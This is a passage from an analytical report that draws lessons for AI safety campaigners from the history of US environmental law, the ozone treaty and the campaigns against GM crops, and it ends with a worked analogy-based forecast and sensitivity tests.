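Nixon also created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that December. But in 1972 he vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its cost, and Congress easily overrode the veto.

### Why the laws outlasted the excitement

The Clean Air Act of 1970 depended less on public pressure than most laws do. The EPA had to set limits on common pollutants strict enough to protect public health, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the agency could not consider cost in doing so. States had to write plans for meeting the limits by a deadline. Any citizen could sue a polluter who broke the rules, or the EPA if it failed to do something the act required.

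These features mattered because attention soon fell, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would suggest. Jeffrey Heninger's *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, written for the research group AI Impacts, reports that support for environmentalism declined in both parties in the mid-to-late 1970s. Many deadlines also slipped. Carmakers won several delays and met most of the 1975 standards only in 1981. But campaigners could sue over missed deadlines, which required a few lawyers rather than a large number of supporters.

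President Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, cut the agency's budget by about a fifth and brought far fewer cases against polluters. But she could not repeal the environmental laws, and the cuts revived the movement. The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, roughly doubled its membership in the first half of the 1980s. The House held Gorsuch in contempt for withholding documents about toxic waste sites, and she resigned in 1983. Congress then strengthened the laws on hazardous waste and water, overriding Reagan's veto of the water bill.

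### The laws in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration cut enforcement in court more severely. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term* counted 16 federal civil lawsuits against polluters in the administration's first year, 76% fewer than in President Biden's first year. Settlements of these lawsuits fell from 112 to 40.

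The Environmental Integrity Project is a critic of the administration, and the headline of Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* indicates that the EPA disputes its account. The two may be counting different things. The group found that the EPA settled more cases administratively, without going to court, but nearly 40% of these concerned only two requirements, on risk-management plans and drinking water systems. Lawsuits are probably a better guide to how the government treats serious pollution.

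Congress and the courts have been more protective. The White House proposed cutting the EPA's budget by more than half, but Congress approved $8.8 billion, only $320 million less than the year before, according to Waste Dive. That protection may not last, since a House committee voted in June 2026 to cut the agency's funding by 20% and its enforcement budget by nearly half, according to the Center for Biological Diversity (*House Committee Passes Spending Bill With Historic Number of Attacks on Environment*, 2026). The same month, a federal appeals court upheld the limit on soot that Biden's EPA had set in 2024, though the agency had asked the judges to throw it out (King, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, 2026). To weaken the limit, the EPA would have to write a new rule and defend it on health grounds.

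Climate rules have done much worse than rules on soot. When the agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous, it argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate car emissions to protect the global climate. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) adds that the change does not affect rules on traditional air pollutants. In September the agency also repealed most of its carbon rules for power plants. Environmental groups are challenging both repeals, and the courts had not finally decided either case by early December, according to Johansson's *GHG Standards Repeal* (2026).

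Congress had explicitly told the EPA to limit pollutants like soot, but the agency had to stretch a 1970 law to cover global warming. An AI law written around the dangers of today's models could be just as hard to apply to later ones.

The laws of the 1970s also face pressure from people who are not hostile to the environment. In November 2026 the Senate voted 62–33 for a bill to speed up permits for energy and other projects (Chastain, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*). The bill would change reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, and critics fear it would make projects harder to challenge in court (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). Its sponsors include two Democrats known for supporting climate action, but Democrats were divided over whether it favours clean energy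 or fossil fuels (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026, *Senate Advances Permitting Overhaul But Roadblocks Loom*).

### How the parties divided

The votes in the House of Representatives show how the partisan division developed, and also that it never covered every environmental issue.

| Year | Bill | House vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | Clean Air Act | 374–1 |
| 1973 | Endangered Species Act | 355–4 |
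| 1987 | Clean water programmes, over Reagan's veto | 401–26 |
| 1990 | Tighter Clean Air Act | 401–25 |
| 2009 | National cap on greenhouse gases | 219–212, with eight Republicans in favour |
| 2016 | Stricter review of toxic chemicals | 403–12 |
| 2022 | Clean energy subsidies | 220–207, with no Republicans in favour |

The 2009 bill never passed the Senate. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, scores members of Congress on how often they vote as it recommends. The gap between the parties' average scores grew from roughly 20 points in the early 1970s to more than 50 by the late 1990s.

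Voters' views changed differently. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. That gap closed during the 1980s, and in 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted more spending. Republican support then fell steeply while Democratic support stayed about level. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap of 15 points in 1997 and over 50 in 2021. In a 2023 Pew survey, the parties differed more on protecting the environment and dealing with climate change than on any of the other 19 priorities.

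AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* concludes that partisan division hurt the movement. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Part of the decline in lawmaking would probably have happened without partisan division, because Congress had already built the basic framework by 1990. The paper's count of laws includes major amendments, which only partly corrects for this.

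### Why the parties divided

Industry money is a common explanation for the partisan division, but it probably did more to widen that division than to start it. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Some conservative think tanks took fossil fuel money and cast doubt on climate science. But until about 1996 a single think tank, the Marshall Institute, produced most of this work, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*. By then Republicans had won the House after campaigning against an energy tax. The division also kept growing after the coalition disbanded.

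The Republican turn towards small government fits the dates even less well. Reagan took office in 1981, yet Republican voters' support for environmental spending rose during the 1980s. The general polarisation of American politics explains some of the later growth, but France and South Korea also have strong partisan conflict, and very little of it is about the environment.

Heninger puts more weight on the alliances that particular people made. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmentalists accepted Gore as an ally and made no serious effort to find an equally prominent Republican. After Gore became vice president in 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, including nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide. The administration kept adding exemptions for particular industries and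 eventually abandoned the tax. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that placed limits on rich countries but not on developing ones. Gore then flew to Kyoto to rescue negotiations on such a treaty. In surveys before and after the debate over Kyoto, overall support for action was unchanged, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

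*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* argues that this history includes little about what environmental groups themselves did, and doubts that they could have produced a Republican counterpart to Gore. Endorsing a Democrat also clearly wasn't enough to split the public. The Sierra Club backed Clinton and Gore in 1992, but it had also endorsed the Democrat Walter Mondale in 1984, and the partisan gap among voters shrank over the next few years.

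The review suggests that the division was inevitable because limits on greenhouse gases threatened fossil fuel companies' profits much more than earlier rules had, and those companies were powerful enough to win over a major party. Consistent with this, some measures with industry support still passed easily. Chemical companies supported the 2016 law on toxic substances. In 2022, 21 Republican senators voted to ratify a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that strongly warm the planet. American manufacturers that were developing replacements backed the amendment. Australia, a major coal exporter, had a similar split over carbon. A Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and its conservative successor repealed it two years later.

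The best evidence for Heninger's side is that seven of the 17 rich countries in a 2021 Pew survey had no significant partisan gap on climate. Britain, his leading example, has since come to support his case less well, because the Conservative leader promised in 2025 to repeal the country's main climate law. The cost of the new demands probably explains why the conflict began when it did, while alliances helped determine how closely it followed party lines. A Republican counterpart to Gore might have delayed the split by some years.

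### What Heninger infers for AI safety

Heninger did this research to help the AI safety movement avoid the same division. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* recommends finding allies in both parties, and continuing to look for them after one party starts to turn away. It also advises against proposing flawed bills that are likely to lose and getting involved in unrelated causes. Local campaigns can help because they often cut across party lines. Heninger cautions against relying too heavily on lessons from one movement.

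If cost caused much of the split, what the AI safety movement demands matters at least as much as which allies it chooses. Mandatory audits would be like the pollution controls of the 1970s, which raised companies' costs but let them keep selling the same products. A freeze on AI development would be closer to carbon limits, because it would threaten the business itself. Demanding a freeze is therefore more likely to push AI companies into a permanent alliance with one party. The AI industry already funds super PACs, so campaigners have less time to find allies than environmentalists had in 1990.

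The advice about unrelated causes is harder to assess. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates can't avoid politics but should avoid any fight that their goals don't require. A reply objects that many people on the left already fear extinction, and that courting the right instead of joining them is a mistake. The environmental record doesn't settle this. According to a review of Heninger's report, the report itself says it is unclear how closely environmental groups were associated with social justice when the split began. Irreplaceable's partners include groups with well-known positions on abortion, labour and climate, so Heninger's advice would favour a separate coalition that asks only for AI rules.

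AI campaigners can copy some parts of the 1970 laws more easily than others. Congress could set deadlines for an AI agency and require it to act. Citizen lawsuits would be harder to copy, because federal courts generally hear only people who can show a concrete injury. People who breathe soot can show one, but fear that a future model will escape human control probably wouldn't qualify. An AI law might instead need to let state attorneys general or employees who report violations sue, though they could face the same objection.

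The AI safety movement would benefit most from reproducing the parties' competition for credit. The Clean Air Act became law eight months after Earth Day because neither Nixon nor Muskie wanted to look weaker on pollution than the other. Candidates who favoured AI regulation did well in November 2026, which gives both parties some reason to compete before the 2028 election. But politicians would find it much harder to get credit for preventing an AI disaster that nobody has seen than for promising cleaner air in 1970, when voters could see and smell the problem.

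### The ozone campaign

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off CFC molecules. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. At the time, nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs.

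American consumers reacted before their government did. Spray cans accounted for about half the country's CFC use, and people could easily switch to pumps and roll-ons. Sales of CFC sprays fell sharply, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Oregon passed the first state ban that year, and federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps, but the larger European countries made only modest cuts.

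Interest then declined. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, scaled back its research on substitutes, and growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics made up for the loss of the spray market. The Natural Resources Defense Council kept up the pressure by suing the EPA under the Clean Air Act in 1984, and the settlement gave the agency until 1987 to decide whether to regulate CFCs further.

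In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted this ozone hole, which served as a warning and made the issue vivid. Researchers still hadn't confirmed that CFCs were the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

Industry had changed its position by then. DuPont said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies, which had already lost their spray business, also wanted European competitors to face the same limits. Harrison partly credits networks of experts who advised governments, with help from public campaigns, for the stricter rules. Some of Reagan's officials opposed the treaty, but he supported it and later called it "a monumental achievement". The Senate approved it 83–0.

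The original treaty was fairly weak. Rich countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which scientists soon found was not enough. But the treaty let its members tighten the schedule by vote, without every parliament ratifying a new treaty, and required them to review the science regularly. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. They gave developing countries ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. The hydrofluorocarbon amendment that the Senate ratified in 2022 is part of the same treaty.

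### Ozone and AI

CFCs and advanced AI both come from a few large companies, and in both cases scientists warned of a global danger before anyone could observe it. The biggest difference is that CFC producers could sell something else, whereas nobody has a safer product that does everything the most capable AI models do. Companies also expect far more profit from those models than DuPont made from CFCs. Scientists could measure ozone directly, but they have no comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping control.

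The order of events is more encouraging for AI campaigners. The United States acted alone on spray cans nine years before the treaty, which gave its companies a reason to want rules for their foreign rivals. A national audit law could have the same effect on American AI companies. An AI treaty could also start with modest duties and let members tighten them by vote. Restrictions on the sale of advanced chips could give countries a reason to join, as the ozone treaty's trade rules on CFCs did, although China is working hard to make its own chips.

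### Provisional codes

| Analogue | Peak | Checked | Code | Main alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American environmentalism | 1970 | End of 1980 | Durable policy | Fading |
| American environmentalism | 1970 | End of 2000 | Splitting | Durable policy |
| Ozone campaign | 1987 | End of 1997 | Durable policy | None that fits well |

The first code is fairly secure. Carmakers had won delays by the end of 1980, but the air, water and wildlife laws were all in force and the EPA was using its powers. A coder could choose "fading" only by treating the missed deadlines as proof that the laws had stopped working.

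The movement's code at thirty years depends on which demand the coder treats as its main one. If it is still the 1970 demand for clean air and water, the right code for 2000 is "durable policy". "Splitting" is correct only if the coder updates the demand to limits on greenhouse gases, which had become the movement's central cause. No such limits were in force in 2000, and Congress was divided along party lines. The clearest reversal came in March 2001, slightly too late for the test, when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty that Clinton had signed.

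One could argue that American attention to ozone peaked in 1975, during the fight over spray cans. The outcome for the United States would still be coded as durable policy, because the federal ban was in force at the end of 1985. The outcome for the world as a whole would not, because the only ozone treaty then had no binding limits.

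## Campaigns against genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

The campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe and the United States come closer to a natural experiment than any other past case. In the 1990s, campaigners in both places faced the same companies, above all Monsanto, and many belonged to the same organisations, such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. In Europe they stopped almost all planting, while American farmers now grow GM crops on more than 70 million hectares.

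The first GM crops to sell widely were soya that could survive Monsanto's weedkiller and maize that made its own insecticide. Both helped farmers but had no benefit that shoppers would notice.

### Europe, 1996 to 1999

In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. American GM soya began arriving in European ports that autumn, mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers couldn't avoid it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how the press moved within a day from celebrating a world first to using phrases like "Hitler's dream". Press coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile, although neither mad cow disease nor Dolly was evidence against GM food.

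*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) compared four rounds of an official EU survey. The table shows the percentage opposed to GM food.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | 52 | 70 |
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |
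| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

(Harrison gives 51% for Britain in 1999, which is slightly too low.)

These figures cover only the "decided public", the roughly half of people surveyed whose answers formed a consistent pattern for or against GM food. According to Gaskell, opponents across the EU rose from 39% to 53% of the decided public between 1996 and 1999. Among everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. So the main change was that people stopped supporting GM food, mostly without becoming firm opponents.

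Governments and shops reacted quickly. Austria and Luxembourg banned an insect-resistant maize in early 1997, weeks after the EU had approved it. In March 1998 Iceland, a small British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would drop GM ingredients. The larger chains had done the same by spring 1999, mainly to avoid losing customers. Their decision then made people more suspicious. One reaction in Gaskell's focus groups was "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

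Activists also tore up experimental fields, often at night. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would oppose new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national governments vote, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority. The European Commission could legally have approved crops despite the deadlock, but it chose not to. The United States took the EU to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had kept up an unlawful moratorium from 1999 to 2003 (Jasanoff, 2008, *Trading Uncertainties*).

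By then the EU had replaced the moratorium with permanent rules. A 2001 directive tightened risk assessment. Two regulations from 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and label food that contained them, even if refining had removed all the modified DNA. In 2015 the EU let countries ban the cultivation of an approved crop without having to prove it was dangerous, and more than half of them did. In 2018 European farmers grew only one GM crop, a type of maize, on about 120,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain.

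The rules have a large gap. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya for animal feed, and shops don't have to label meat and milk from animals that ate it.

Most scientists who study the subject consider approved GM foods as safe as ordinary ones. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the technology, says that Europe's rules caused "the general collapse of agricultural biotechnology in Europe" even though no one had identified a new hazard. That criticism doesn't change how this report codes the campaign's outcome.

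### The United States: approval first, arguments later

The American movement was older than the European one. In *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, Schurman and Munro (2006) trace opposition to agricultural biotechnology to the United States thirty years earlier. Many of the activists had come from anti-war, anti-corporate and environmental groups, according to FoodAnthropology's review of their book, *Fighting for the Future of Food*.

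Campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops had little influence over approvals in the United States. In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws were enough to regulate the crops. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle food safety, the Department of Agriculture plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency any insecticide that a plant produced. In 1992 the FDA decided that most GM foods needed no special approval, so companies consulted it voluntarily. By 2000 more than half of American soya was genetically modified.

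Jasanoff calls the American approach product-based because regulators looked at a crop's traits rather than how a company had made it. Leading molecular biologists had encouraged this approach since the laboratory rules of the 1970s by presenting genetic engineering as precise and predictable. Britain and the EU treated genetic engineering itself as a reason for caution.

The approach survived a serious failure. The EPA had approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, only for animal feed and industrial use, because one of its proteins might cause allergies. In September 2000 campaign groups announced that tests had found it in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products, and the manufacturer, Aventis, withdrew the maize. Government scientists tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them. The EPA stopped approving crops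 for feed alone, but Congress didn't require approval or labels for GM food in general.

The StarLink incident was a warning shot about regulation rather than health, and campaigners had discovered it themselves. But the party in power did not want their remedy under either President Clinton or President Bush, who both supported the industry.

American campaigners did better where a few companies bought most of a crop. Monsanto gave up its GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other large buyers rejected it, and shelved GM wheat in 2004, when farmers feared losing customers abroad.

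Campaigners then concentrated on state referendums to require labels. Oregon voters rejected labelling by more than two to one in 2002. California voters rejected it in 2012, with 49% in favour, after food and seed companies spent about $46 million, five times as much as supporters. Common Dreams' *Millions Against Monsanto* (2013), published five days before Washington State voted on a similar measure, argued that corporations "can be outsmarted and outmaneuvered". The Washington measure also got 49%. In 2014 a second Oregon measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

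Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014 without a referendum. It took effect in July 2016, and later that month President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it. The Senate had passed the federal bill 63–30 with votes from both parties. Companies must now disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but they can use a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture can't fine companies that fail to comply.

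### Why the outcomes differed

GM food was easy to oppose because it didn't benefit consumers. The survey data support this, since Europeans accepted medical uses of biotechnology even when they considered them risky. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. But the crops didn't benefit American consumers either, so this doesn't explain why only Europe restricted them.

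Lower trust in regulators better explains the difference, at least at the start. In Jasanoff's account, British government depends heavily on experts whom people trust personally, and mad cow disease badly damaged that trust. American agencies had no comparable scandal. But support for GM food fell in most of the older EU member states between 2002 and 2005, even though Gaskell and colleagues found that trust in scientists and industry had improved substantially by 2005 and saw no sign of a wider disenchantment with science. This suggests that something other than distrust kept the opposition going, though distrust may have started it.

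Public opinion wasn't decisive either. In 2005 Canadians viewed GM food much as Europeans did, while Americans thought it more beneficial and less risky. Canada nonetheless grew GM crops on millions of hectares and didn't require labels.

The sociologist Rachel Schurman puts more emphasis on the industry's structure. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman (2004) argues that social movement scholars had focused on campaigns against governments and neglected how some industries are more vulnerable to pressure than others. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) apply this argument to Britain, where campaigners effectively closed the market to genetically modified foods, and to the United States, where they had a negligible impact. A few chains dominated British food retailing and sold many products under their own names, so a scare about ingredients directly threatened their reputations.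 In the United States, retailing was less concentrated and campaigners also faced powerful food brands.

The view that food retailers decided the outcome fits Britain well, because shops dropped GM foods even though Tony Blair's government supported GM crops. It also fits the GM potato in the United States. But retailers' decisions can't explain why Austria and Luxembourg banned GM maize a year before the supermarket chain Iceland made its announcement.

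Sympathetic politicians helped bring about both those earlier bans and the moratorium. Harrison emphasises the Greens, who had entered several governments by 1999. However, of the five governments that led the moratorium, only France's and Italy's included Greens, so other parties must have had their own reasons to support it.

I think the most important difference between Europe and the United States was that national governments in Europe could block approvals. A campaign that persuaded a handful of them could stop new crops across the EU, while an American campaign had to persuade Congress or a federal agency. Companies wanted uniform rules in both places. In Europe they had to accept strict ones, because the strictest countries could otherwise keep blocking approvals, but in the United States they could ask Congress to replace Vermont's labeling rule with a weaker one.

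The EU's rules were still a compromise that required approval for GM crops rather than banning them. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* describes how the food crisis strengthened the opponents of GM crops, while WTO rules strengthened those who thought science could assess the risks. With only two main cases and at least five differences between them, nobody can measure how much each difference contributed to the outcomes.

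Vermont's labeling law is a worrying precedent for AI campaigners who want states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. A strict state law could force Congress to act, as Vermont's did, but Congress might respond with a weaker law.

### Harrison's lessons for AI protests

In a separate 2023 study, Harrison examined the European crop protests to see whether AI protests could cause a pause led by the United States alone within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops, surveyed six historians, and spent another ten hours on research about social movements. He considers the historical part more reliable than the lessons for AI.

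He concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to win in the short run. The public was already worried, and the GM campaign had shown that opinion and policy could change within three years without a disaster. The main obstacle was that no party in power supported a pause.

That premise is now partly out of date, because AI safety campaigners have allies in both American parties and super PACs that support them. Most of these allies want standards and audits, however, so Harrison's assessment still looks largely right for a pause.

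Harrison's premise about lobbying has held up less well. He thought the biotechnology industry of the 1990s had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were doing in 2023, which made the European victory encouraging. He cited more than $140 million of American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or roughly $25 million a year. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Harrison had warned that the comparison might change quickly. Monsanto never funded its critics, and he didn't foresee that an AI company would also fund the other side, as Anthropic did with its $40 million.

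Harrison found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people against GM crops in the late 1990s. Small groups got attention with stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes. The tiny AI rallies of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence that the AI safety movement is fading than they first seem. But GM campaigners could also pressure supermarkets, and AI campaigners have no obvious equivalent target. Harrison doubted that boycotts would stop AI development, partly because people use AI for so many different things.

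### New genomic techniques

Gene editing has been the main test of Europe's rules since then. It changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point and need not add genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GMO law. Because the law focused on how a plant was made, it covered the new technique automatically, and anyone who wanted looser rules had to change the law.

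That took eight years. The Commission proposed a change in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025. The Council approved it on 21 April 2026, with six countries against and three abstaining (Council of the EU, 2026). According to Inf'OGM, the 18 countries in favour had 66.59% of the EU's population. They needed 65%, so the law would have failed if Greece or Portugal had abstained.

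The Parliament gave its approval on 17 June. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the two categories in the regulation:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants covered | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Approval | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation under the GMO rules |
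| Labelling | Seed bags only | Full labelling and tracing |
| Can a country ban growing it? | No general right | Yes |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides can't enter the first category, so the types of crop that started the controversy remain under strict rules. According to the European Commission, the regulation will apply from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants stay under the old law until then.

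Opponents are still fighting the EU's new rules, and GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported two court challenges in September. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) explains that part of the dispute is about the decision not to require labels. England loosened its rules earlier, through a 2023 law and regulations in 2025, but a case over those regulations was due back in the High Court in November for a hearing that could force changes (Case (2026), *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*).

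The new law is a defeat for the campaigners, but a limited one. Legislators exempted part of a newer technology and left the original rules in place. GMWatch's *Review 606*, written from the campaigners' side, says that the industry still hasn't rolled back the restrictions on older GM crops. An AI law could gain a similar exemption if developers found a new way to build capable systems and persuaded politicians that it was safer.

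### Provisional codes

| Analogue | Peak | Checked | Code | Main alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European GM crops | 1999 | End of 2009 | Durable policy | None that fits well |
| American GM crops | 2000 | End of 2010 | Fading | None that fits well |
| American GM labelling | 2014 | End of 2024 | Fading | Durable policy |

The code for Europe is well supported. At the end of 2009 the rules of 2001 and 2003 were in force, several countries had bans, and farmers could grow only one GM crop. Public opposition hadn't weakened either. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* reported that strong support for GM food was down to 5% in the EU's 2010 survey. Most of the campaign's supporters had asked for caution and labels, though someone who thinks the movement's main demand was a complete ban would reject the code.

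The code for the United States is less certain because attention rose twice, once around StarLink and again during the labelling referendums. A coder should confirm both peaks with press counts. In 2010 there was no general law requiring approval or labelling of GM food, and the political parties weren't divided over whether to pass one. Attention revived a few years later, so a movement coded as fading can come back.

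The later peak fails the test for durable policy because the federal disclosure law has no fines and, at the end of 2024, still exempted refined ingredients with no detectable modified DNA. These include many sugars and oils, which are among the most common GM ingredients in American food. The law is still the main argument for passing the test, because disclosure had been compulsory since 2022 and campaigners had asked for labels. A coder who accepts any compulsory disclosure as meeting the movement's demand would code the later peak as a pass.

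## A worked forecast and how much the choice of cases changes it

This example forecast uses six of the past campaigns: the nuclear freeze, recombinant DNA, GM crops in Europe, GM crops in the United States, American environmentalism, and West German nuclear power. No panel of experts has rated how closely they resemble the AI safety movement, so the similarity ratings here are illustrative. The example is meant to show which choices the forecast depends on.

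### The six cases combined

| Analogue | Peak and horizon | Rating | Main reason for the rating | Ten-year code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American nuclear freeze | 1982, 1992 | 7 | Insiders and the public both warned of catastrophe | Fading |
| Recombinant DNA | 1977, 1987 | 6 | Scientists raised the alarm about their own work | Fading |
| European GM crops | 1999, 2009 | 6 | A few companies with a new product, and very small protests | Durable policy |
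| American GM crops | 2000, 2010 | 5 | Same political system, but less fear of catastrophe | Fading |
| American environmentalism | 1970, 1980 | 5 | Same political system, but harm that voters could see | Durable policy |
| West German nuclear power | 1986, 1996 | 4 | Companies with a lot to lose, but at sites that neighbours could block | Splitting |

The ozone campaign is missing because it involved many of the same groups as American environmentalism and ended in a treaty rather than a national law.

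The ratings add up to 33. Each outcome's share is the total rating of the cases that ended that way, divided by 33:

- Durable policy: (6 + 5) / 33 = 11/33 = 33%
- Fading: (7 + 6 + 5) / 33 = 18/33 = 55%
- Splitting: 4/33 = 12%

The highest-rated-analogue rule, which did slightly better than pooling in Green and Armstrong's experiment, also gives fading, because the freeze has the highest rating.

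If someone registered these shares as probabilities for September 2036, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.33 if concern fades, 0.76 if it becomes durable policy and 1.18 if the movement splits. Giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.67 whichever occurred, so the registered forecast would do better only if concern fades.

In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) derived the formula for the weighted shares from the simple condition that someone who pools two sets of past cases should end up with beliefs between those that each set supports on its own. For example, if two doctors have seen different patients and both think an operation will probably succeed, they should still think so after exchanging records.

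This condition doesn't settle how to rate the cases or which ones to use, so the reference class problem remains.

### Removing and adding cases

The leave-one-out test removes each case in turn and recalculates the shares from the rest.

| Case removed | Durable policy | Fading | Splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| American nuclear freeze | 42% | 42% | 15% |
| Recombinant DNA | 41% | 44% | 15% |
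| European GM crops | 19% | 67% | 15% |
| American GM crops | 39% | 46% | 14% |
| American environmentalism | 21% | 64% | 14% |
| West German nuclear power | 38% | 62% | 0% |

Depending on which case is removed, durable policy ranges from 19% to 42% and fading from 42% to 67%. Fading stays ahead unless the freeze is removed, which puts both outcomes at 42%. The highest-rated-analogue rule then gives no answer, because recombinant DNA (fading) and European crops (durable policy) tie at 6. The tie-breaker fails too, because each outcome has one other case rated 5.

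Without West Germany, the estimated chance of splitting drops to 0%, which is too low for a movement already quarrelling over Anthropic. One remedy is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome. If all six real cases, including West Germany, count equally, this gives 3/9 (33%) for durable policy, 4/9 (44%) for fading and 2/9 (22%) for splitting.

Adding cases can push the forecast in either direction. Adding the ozone campaign, with a rating of 5, raises the chance of durable policy to 42%, lowers the chance of fading to 47% and puts the chance of splitting at 11%. Someone who counts ozone separately from American environmentalism could also count the American campaign for GM labels separately from the earlier fight over GM crops. Adding only the labelling campaign, also at 5, gives 29% for durable policy, 61% for fading and 11% for splitting. Adding both campaigns gives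 37%, 53% and 9% respectively, which is close to the original forecast.

### Changing the codes

Four of the six cases have a plausible alternative code, and the choice of code matters much more than leaving out a case.

| Change of code | Durable policy | Fading | Splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Freeze becomes durable policy | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Recombinant DNA becomes durable policy | 52% | 36% | 12% |
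| Both become durable policy | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| American environmentalism becomes fading | 18% | 70% | 12% |
| West German nuclear power becomes fading | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Changing the freeze's code alone reverses the forecast, and the highest-rated-analogue rule then gives durable policy as well.

A coder who accepts partial success for either the freeze or recombinant DNA will probably accept it for the other. In both cases, campaigners got part of what they wanted without a national law that bound everyone. The freeze preceded arms treaties, and the biologists got safety guidelines that loosened over time. A consistently lenient coder would therefore get 73%.

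The stricter codes fit the question about AI better. In the American version, durable policy requires a federal law, outside checks and recent enforcement. A forecaster who counts the freeze as a success because arsenals later shrank applies a looser standard to the past than to the future. The 73% would suit a different question, such as whether AI becomes less dangerous in some way that campaigners can partly take credit for.

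### Errors and bias in the ratings

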